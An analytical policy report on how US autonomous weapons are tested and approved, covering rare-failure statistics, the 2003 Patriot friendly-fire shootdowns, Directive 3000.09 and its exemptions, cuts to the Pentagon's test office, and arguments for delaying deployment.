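Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes how some US units in Iraq used software to pick the safest convoy routes from records of past attacks. The software once recommended a road that had been one of the most dangerous in the area, because convoys had stopped using it and there were no recent attacks on it. A convoy took the road, and US soldiers died in an attack. The software had processed its data correctly, but the soldiers' change of routes had made the road look safe. A test on older records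 could easily have missed this problem.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a drone makes 3,000 test flights and never attacks the wrong target. Its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. A weapon that fails with probability p on each flight has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent flights without a failure. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent.

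Under the "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen an operation go disastrously wrong.

| Flawless trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures if 100,000 drones fly once each |
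|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But a test that could lower the limit to one failure would need 300,000 flights, three times as many as the fleet will ever make. If each flight destroyed a drone at the Pentagon's target price of $3,000, the test would cost $900 million, most of the budget for Drone Dominance. Testers could save money by flying unarmed drones and landing them, but they would need just as many flights.

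Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones. If a drone fails on one flight in ten, there is a 96 per cent chance that it will fail at least once in 30 test flights.

### Shared software, updates and enemies

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the weapon will meet the same mix of situations in war as in the test. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a software-controlled drone. If testers fly it 3,000 times over one desert range in May, they mostly test the same software against the same background. If the software mistakes umbrellas for rifles, another 3,000 flights in dry weather won't reveal the fault.

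Shared software also makes failures happen at the same time. If 100,000 soldiers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a terrible mistake, about 100 will make one, probably scattered over many places and months. Commanders may learn something from the early ones. If 100,000 drones share a fault that appears only in wet snow, the fault may go unnoticed until the first snowfall, when hundreds could fail in one morning.

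A second drone may be a poor check on the first. Suppose two drones must agree on a target before either attacks, and each is wrong once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million times. But if they run the same software and see the same scene, they will usually make the same mistake, so the risk stays close to 1 in 1,000.

When drones share software, engineers who find a fault can correct it in every drone overnight, faster than anyone could retrain 100,000 soldiers. But the corrected software is a new version, and the earlier 3,000 flights are weaker evidence about it. *Patriot/MEADS*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), says that a 2010 version of the software for Patriot, an air-defence system, did better against some kinds of threat and worse against others. If a drone gets new software every two weeks, testers would have to make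 more than 200 flights a day to complete 3,000 on each version. They can rerun old tests in simulation, but those are best at catching faults that someone already thought to look for.

Enemies make old test results even less reliable, because a disguise that testers see once in 10,000 flights may soon be on every enemy vehicle. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and unanticipated situations.

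Machine learning makes a weapon's behavior harder to predict. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, contrasts systems that use it with older ones such as Patriot, which follow rules written by engineers. After an accident with a rule-based system, engineers can trace which rule produced the result. A system that learned from examples may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. Patriot should therefore have been one of the easier automated weapons to understand before a war.

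### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks an object, which its computer classifies and shows to operators as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

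Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several faults combined:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft.
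- The Tornado should have answered the battery's coded signal automatically to show that it was friendly. Its equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit.
- The battery could have tried a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the other air traffic.

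The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

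Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the accidents. By his account, radar interference on 2 April produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the battery was in automatic mode, the order led to a launch. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

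Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both of them the second look failed. If Hawley is right, a precaution that commanders had improvised within ten days helped cause the second accident. If Central Command is right, the crews treated one another's reports as independent confirmation even though they all used the same kind of equipment.

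Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and disabled it, without injuring anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and hit at least eight. But the board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that batteries were often isolated from the rest of the air defences. Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly flights outnumbered the nine missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

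Patriot's failure rate depends on whether one counts engagements or flights. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one flight in 20,000. Testers would have needed 60,000 flights without a friendly aircraft being shot down to show beforehand, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below that rate, which is more flights than the coalition flew in the war.

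Hawley traces the crews' trust back to Safeguard, the 1970s defence against nuclear missiles from which Patriot's automatic mode came. Safeguard worked at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be present, but Patriot works lower down, among aircraft that are harder to tell apart. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied more on the automatic mode while shortening training and using less experienced crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

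The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise, but he doubts that people can watch a screen for 23 hours and 59 minutes and then take over competently in the last minute. He still accepts automatic fire against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. He advises building trust gradually and separately for each situation, so a good record against missiles would not justify automatic fire in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

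### What earlier tests had shown

Patriot's mistakes should not have surprised the Army. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that described "very high 'fratricide' levels", meaning attacks on friendly forces, in tests in the early 1990s. The problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, Patriot would have shot down four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* dates the 2002 exercise to April, less than a year before the invasion.

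Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that developers did not fully fix the errors these tests had revealed, and that the crews' training did not include information about them. Philip Coyle, who headed the Pentagon's test office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that hitting targets had taken priority over avoiding friendly fire. The Defense Science Board said it remained puzzled that there had never been enough support to repair the faulty identification equipment properly.

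Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the official name for the invasion). That may be generous, since a warning that crews will trust a machine too much is likely to prove right eventually. Hawley says that specialists like him are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting how many or when. The tests gave the Army good reason to expect that Patriot might fire at friendly aircraft, but they could not show how many it would shoot down, if any.

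The Army later changed the software and the training. In 2009, DOT&E's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* reported that Patriot still misclassified some targets in ground tests and engaged some it should not have. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### What each kind of test adds

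Simulation is the cheapest way to run thousands of trials, including ones too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. But it reveals only failures that follow from what its designers put in. A simulated Tornado whose identification equipment always works would not have exposed the problem in Kuwait. Simulation is still useful. In 2010, the test office could not determine how well the whole Patriot system would perform against aircraft, cruise missiles or drones, because the Army had not done the necessary simulation runs.

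**Live trials** expose faults in real equipment, but the military can afford few of them for expensive weapons. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had undergone only four operational tests before the 2003 war, the Los Angeles Times reported. Of the seven missiles involved, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Four tests are enough to reveal frequent failures, but far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 20,000 flights. Small drones are cheap enough for many more trials.

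**Exercises** add crews, commanders and other units, so they can reveal misplaced trust or a misunderstood order. They need to surprise the crew. In 2010, a Patriot crew knew about a simulated cyberattack in advance, and the test office judged the data on their response to be biased. Exercises are also easy to cut short. Because money and time were limited, a 2009 Patriot trial left out the phases in which units move around and keep operating over time, and the Army could not test 18 of 102 critical tasks.

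**Limited deployment** puts the weapon among real civilians and enemies, at the risk of killing the wrong people. The military could reduce that risk by running the software in a war zone, hiding its proposed targets from the people who decide, and later comparing its choices with theirs. This would reveal many technical errors, but not whether operators would trust the software too much, since they would never see its proposals.

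After-action data are the best evidence about wider effects, provided someone checks them honestly. In 1991, the Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged, and later reduced its claim to 24. A congressional inquiry found good evidence for at most four. According to Hawley, the apparent success of 1991 made the Army complacent about the automatic mode, so the mistaken combat record may have contributed to the deaths in 2003.

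Much of the Pentagon's testing also comes too late. Hawley writes that most serious evaluation happens when a design is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to change it. He would have experienced operators try prototypes much earlier. The Gauntlet contests for attack drones could be an improvement, because companies can redesign their drones between rounds. But the reported results mostly cover range and scores on mock missions, which don't show how often a drone would hit the wrong person.

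### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which reported Patriot's problems in 2009 and 2010, is now much smaller. The armed services conduct most tests, while the office oversees the tests and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office cut to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The order removed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the civilian posts, depending on the earlier count used. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds up to 89. The office's budget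 fell by almost 80 per cent, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

By January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts again. Its oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, there were about three programmes for every civilian post before the cut, and about four in January 2026. These averages understate the problem, because staff told GAO they had been given programmes outside their expertise. They said this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

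Weapons that the Pentagon buys through its faster procedures may get even less scrutiny. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. Shorter testing is also a concern in the debate over the rules for autonomous weapons, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise within 90 days, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026).

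Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's independent test office did redundant work that slowed weapons deliveries, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services would still do their own testing.

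Patriot's history gives some reason to doubt that. The services' own exercises had revealed the danger to friendly aircraft, yet the Army took the system to war without fixing the problem. An independent office can at least tell Congress about such a problem, and it has less to lose than the people running the programme, but it can't make anyone act. In 2009, the office reported that the Army had addressed only one of the eight recommendations the office had made about Patriot the year before.

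## What must be checked before a US autonomous weapon is fielded, and is it?

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers needs testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

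### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not require a human operator to be in the loop whenever forces use autonomous capabilities, though many people believe it does. It sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets, a procedure that would be pointless if a person had to start every attack. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. In June 2026 a Pentagon official nonetheless claimed that, under the directive, an operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

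The directive requires designers to allow the people using a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a rule about design, so a weapon could comply even if a hurried commander exercised little judgment. A separate rule requires the people who use the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of the same weapon. The Research Service adds that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

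A commander might therefore satisfy the directive by deciding at dusk that a robot may attack anyone who digs beside a certain stretch of road before dawn. Officials could also conclude that only a decision on each person is appropriate when a weapon targets people. This flexibility is useful because a ship's missile defence and a robot that hunts people shouldn't have the same rule. But it also makes it very hard for outsiders to show that a particular weapon violates the directive.

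### What the tests must show

Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions it will take by itself and how to switch them off. These rules apply however the military buys the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's test office oversees the programme.

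After the first operational tests, engineers must check that new software hasn't weakened critical safety features, using simulation where they can. Any new mode of operation needs its own tests. The military must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly when a fault appears.

The directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials. It calls for unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels", which it says doesn't mean the lowest possible level, since a weapon could reach that by never firing. That is sensible, but without set numbers, one programme could stop testing after 300 flawless flights and another after 30,000. Both could claim sufficient confidence, though the second would have far better evidence. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but if any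 exist, they don't seem to be public.

### The two senior reviews

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training make it possible |
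| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in the data, the surroundings and how forces use the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

In the first review, the officials must also confirm that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to bystanders. For the robot by the road, they would have to consider the family asleep thirty metres away. They would not have to require a person to approve each shot, and the directive does not specify how many farmers the robot may kill by mistake.

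Lab work and field experiments need no senior approval. But "fielding" includes any operational use, even of a prototype. To compare autonomous weapons by how well they do in combat, Project Agincourt would first need both approvals or a waiver for each one that isn't exempt.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, a robot approved for attacking radars in a desert would need another review before it could be used to attack people in a city. The rule is harder to apply to a drone that gets new software every two weeks, because each update may be too small to require a review even if a year of updates substantially changes the weapon.

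### Which weapons skip the senior reviews?

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone with such a mode needs both reviews even if its operators plan to choose every target themselves.

The directive also exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon that target objects. Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, or when they defend unmanned vehicles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects are also exempt.

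| Example | Does the directive apply? | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that a pilot steers all the way | Probably not, since it leaves out manually guided munitions | No |
| Drone that homes in on a person the operator has marked | Yes | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Software that recommends the digger as a target | Probably not, if it isn't part of a weapon | No |
| Supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base | Yes | No |
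| Robot that attacks anyone digging by the road | Yes | Yes, both |
| Landmine | No | No |

Most of the drones the Pentagon is now buying in bulk are probably in the first two rows, so it could deliver hundreds of thousands of them without any senior review.

Breaking Defense cites Patriot as a weapon that fits the exemption for defences. Patriot killed three airmen in 2003, but an aircraft counts as an object even with people inside. An incoming missile justifies letting a weapon fire quickly, but not skipping a review that would take place years earlier. The better argument for the exemption is that the military already understands its air defences well, but Patriot's history makes that hard to accept.

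The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. The person supervising a base's defences no longer has to be at the base, so a network failure could leave no one able to see what the weapon is doing. The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is also new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fight enemy tanks it happened to meet, even though tanks have crews.

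The lack of a senior review for targeting software may matter more. Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI contributed. Either way, a perfect review of the weapon would not have prevented the strike, because the error was in the information about the target.

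### Lawyers, waivers and Congress

Lawyers must review every purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon for compliance with US and international law, especially the law of war. They assess a type of weapon and its intended use, so they can't determine in advance whether a particular attack would be proportionate. For an autonomous weapon, they also depend heavily on the testers, because they can't judge whether a robot distinguishes farmers from people planting bombs well enough without reliable figures on how often it mistakes one for the other.

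In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries. The waiver doesn't cover the testing and legal review, which other parts of the directive require. But when the senior reviews are waived, those officials no longer have to confirm that the testing and legal review were done properly.

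The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. The Pentagon may put some of this in a classified annex. Earlier laws require it to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

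These duties keep Congress informed but give it no veto. A 30-day delay can also cover most of a modern air campaign. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, so if the Pentagon had waived the reviews for a weapon on the first day, Congress might not have learned of it until about a week before the campaign ended.

### Has any weapon gone through the senior reviews?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that had. The first explanation seems more likely, because the exemptions are broad and the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experiments.

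The Pentagon has since become less open. In January 2023 it told campaigners who asked about past reviews that it couldn't comment on specific weapons. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. There seems to be no public evidence that the senior reviews have ever approved or stopped a weapon. Congress may know more, since the annual reports have to cover approvals.

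The original procedure may have discouraged people from using it. Paul Scharre said the 2012 directive told developers they needed a review but not how to get one. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to advise them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought this was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". They are probably right that a clearer procedure makes autonomous weapons easier to develop, but it also makes it harder for developers to claim they didn't know they needed a review.

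### What auditors found in ten AI projects

The best recent evidence on whether Pentagon projects follow the department's principles comes from GAO, the congressional audit agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including systems that identify targets automatically, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. NPR describes their answers in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, published by KJZZ.

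| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in using the system in operations? | Yes, in 6 of 10 projects |
| Did the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | No, in 4 of 10 |
| Would someone monitor the system continuously after deployment? | "Don't know" in 3 of 10 |

The first result is not necessarily bad, because most honest teams would find some risks in a military AI system. It would be useful to know whether the other four found none or had not looked. The second result is more worrying. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on those four projects said none of the requirements matched the tenets. That doesn't prove the systems are unsafe. Some projects were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

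The third result could matter most for weapons, because under the directive senior officials can't approve fielding an autonomous weapon unless a monitoring regime is in place. If one of the three projects were such a weapon, an answer of "don't know" would not meet that requirement. But the ten projects were less than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, and not all of them were weapons.

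Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. They carry more weight for weapons, because the directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, which sets out how to put the tenets into practice. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

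The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve problems together didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended addressing the staff shortage and giving the council a charter. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

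In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that doesn't do quite what people want. This view is reasonable for software that drafts reports, but much less so for software that picks out people to kill. His AI strategy that month also redefined Responsible AI to include using models free of any restrictions from their makers that could limit lawful military uses. Such restrictions are central to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

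### The April targeting doctrine

The unpublished targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it also says, according to Bloomberg, that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting and don't authorise any weapon. An autonomous weapon aimed at people would still need both senior reviews.

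The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and says that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide any.

Pentagon officials say none of this removes people from targeting. One told Bloomberg that the department "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said its new network of AI agents would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

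These statements describe current policy, which a later official could change. They are also easier to satisfy than they sound, because a commander who approves 400 recommendations a day is formally in charge of every decision, even with little time for each. The official also said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot's automatic mode has selected targets for decades, so the official's claim can be true only if "AI" excludes older systems that follow fixed rules.

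### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by 5 December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. If officials have changed it privately, the law requires them to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

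It is hard to tell from the memorandum what the new rules will be. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could do that, so this definition alone would not require anyone to approve each attack.

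Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, fears that a rushed revision will weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which allies might bar US forces from their bases or airspace. That risk, he added, would give adversaries a reason to trick poorly tested weapons into causing such incidents. Hegseth had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS.

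Others are less worried. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months, which is an argument for reviewing policy every year. Horowitz trusts the military to want reliable weapons because soldiers don't want a drone that might attack them. That incentive is weaker when a malfunction is more likely to harm farmers than soldiers. Horowitz also thinks Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

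### Delay as a risk

Hegseth has already speeded up the checks on one class of weapon. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on counter-drone systems, a response to a surge of unauthorised drones over US bases. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists the main changes:

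- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk.
- They may give interim approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- They should use earlier approvals and test data for comparable systems.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

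Anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth told officials, in a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November, to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

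Delay can kill people, because an attack on a base that is waiting six months for a jammer could kill far more people than a fault in the equipment. Many counter-drone systems only detect or jam drones, and those that shoot usually aim at unmanned machines. The memo also leaves the rules on using these systems unchanged and doesn't allow anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

But the announcement doesn't mention requiring a signed explanation for approvals, so officials have a personal reason to say yes. Reusing test data also needs care, as Patriot's history shows, because a system that did well in an empty desert may behave differently beside a busy airport.

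The memo largely leaves the senior reviews unchanged, because supervised weapons that defend bases from drones were already exempt from them. It speeds up the remaining checks on these weapons, such as those by lawyers and safety engineers. The corrected version also removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel's help. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

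### The Senate's proposed law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. In its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the details. Weapons would have to:

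- allow human supervision and let people intervene or stop an attack;
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The bill would also write the senior reviews into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Democrats wrote most of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill is not an attempt to stop autonomous weapons.

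Under the proposal, a weapon could still choose its own targets without a human in the loop, as long as someone could supervise and stop it. That requirement might be hard to meet for a drone designed to keep fighting after jamming has cut its radio link, depending largely on whether "allow" means that supervision must be possible throughout the attack. The proposal would still leave "appropriate" undefined.

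The records and the database may be the most useful parts. If a robot shot a farmer, investigators could see what it had classed as a bomb, and engineers could check whether other robots had made the same mistake. The bill would also make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against realistic enemies, just after Hegseth cut that office's staff. The robotics command proposed in the same bill would have its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would be created to spread robots through the military, but it could also help decide whether they were ready.

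None of this was law by 5 December. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final bill and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and it is unclear whether that bill will keep the provisions on autonomous weapons. If it doesn't, Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, could try again in the 2028 bill, though the president could veto it.

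## Should deployment wait until the effects are understood?

Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone systems requires officials to explain why they have delayed a weapon. Many critics of autonomous weapons instead want none fielded until someone has shown how they affect soldiers, civilians and the way armies decide to kill. This demand applies to weapons that select people as targets and, to a lesser extent, to software that recommends such targets. Hardly anyone extends it to robots that defuse bombs.

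### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many jobs, factories and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

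The moral deskilling that Vallor warns of would fit this pattern. It would usually take much longer to show up than a technical fault. If robots took over watching roads at night in 2028, nothing might seem wrong for years, because the majors supervising them would have learned the work as lieutenants. By about 2045 those majors would have retired, and the army would have few people left who could teach the skill.

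The first people to use a new weapon or live near it face the greatest risk. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, describes a "first-generation problem": nobody will know exactly what mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots have made them. A company can release a faulty web browser and repair it later, but the faults of a first-generation weapon may kill people. Soldiers might later get a safer robot because of what engineers learned from the deaths of civilians.

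The study came only after thousands of robots were already in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lin said people were generally surprised to hear how large a role robots played in the military, according to Cal Poly (2009), which published the study.

Waiting also keeps a choice open, because an army can end a delay on any day but can't bring back the dead or take back a design that other armies and militias have copied. Suppose a new robot would save 50 lives a year if it works as hoped, but would otherwise kill 200 people before the army withdraws it, and that two years of study would show which is true. Waiting would then mean 100 more deaths if the robot is good and 200 fewer if it is bad. If p is the probability that it is good, waiting is better when 200(1 − p) > 100p, or when p is below two-thirds. A commander who is 60 per cent confident in the robot should therefore wait, even though it will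 probably work as hoped.

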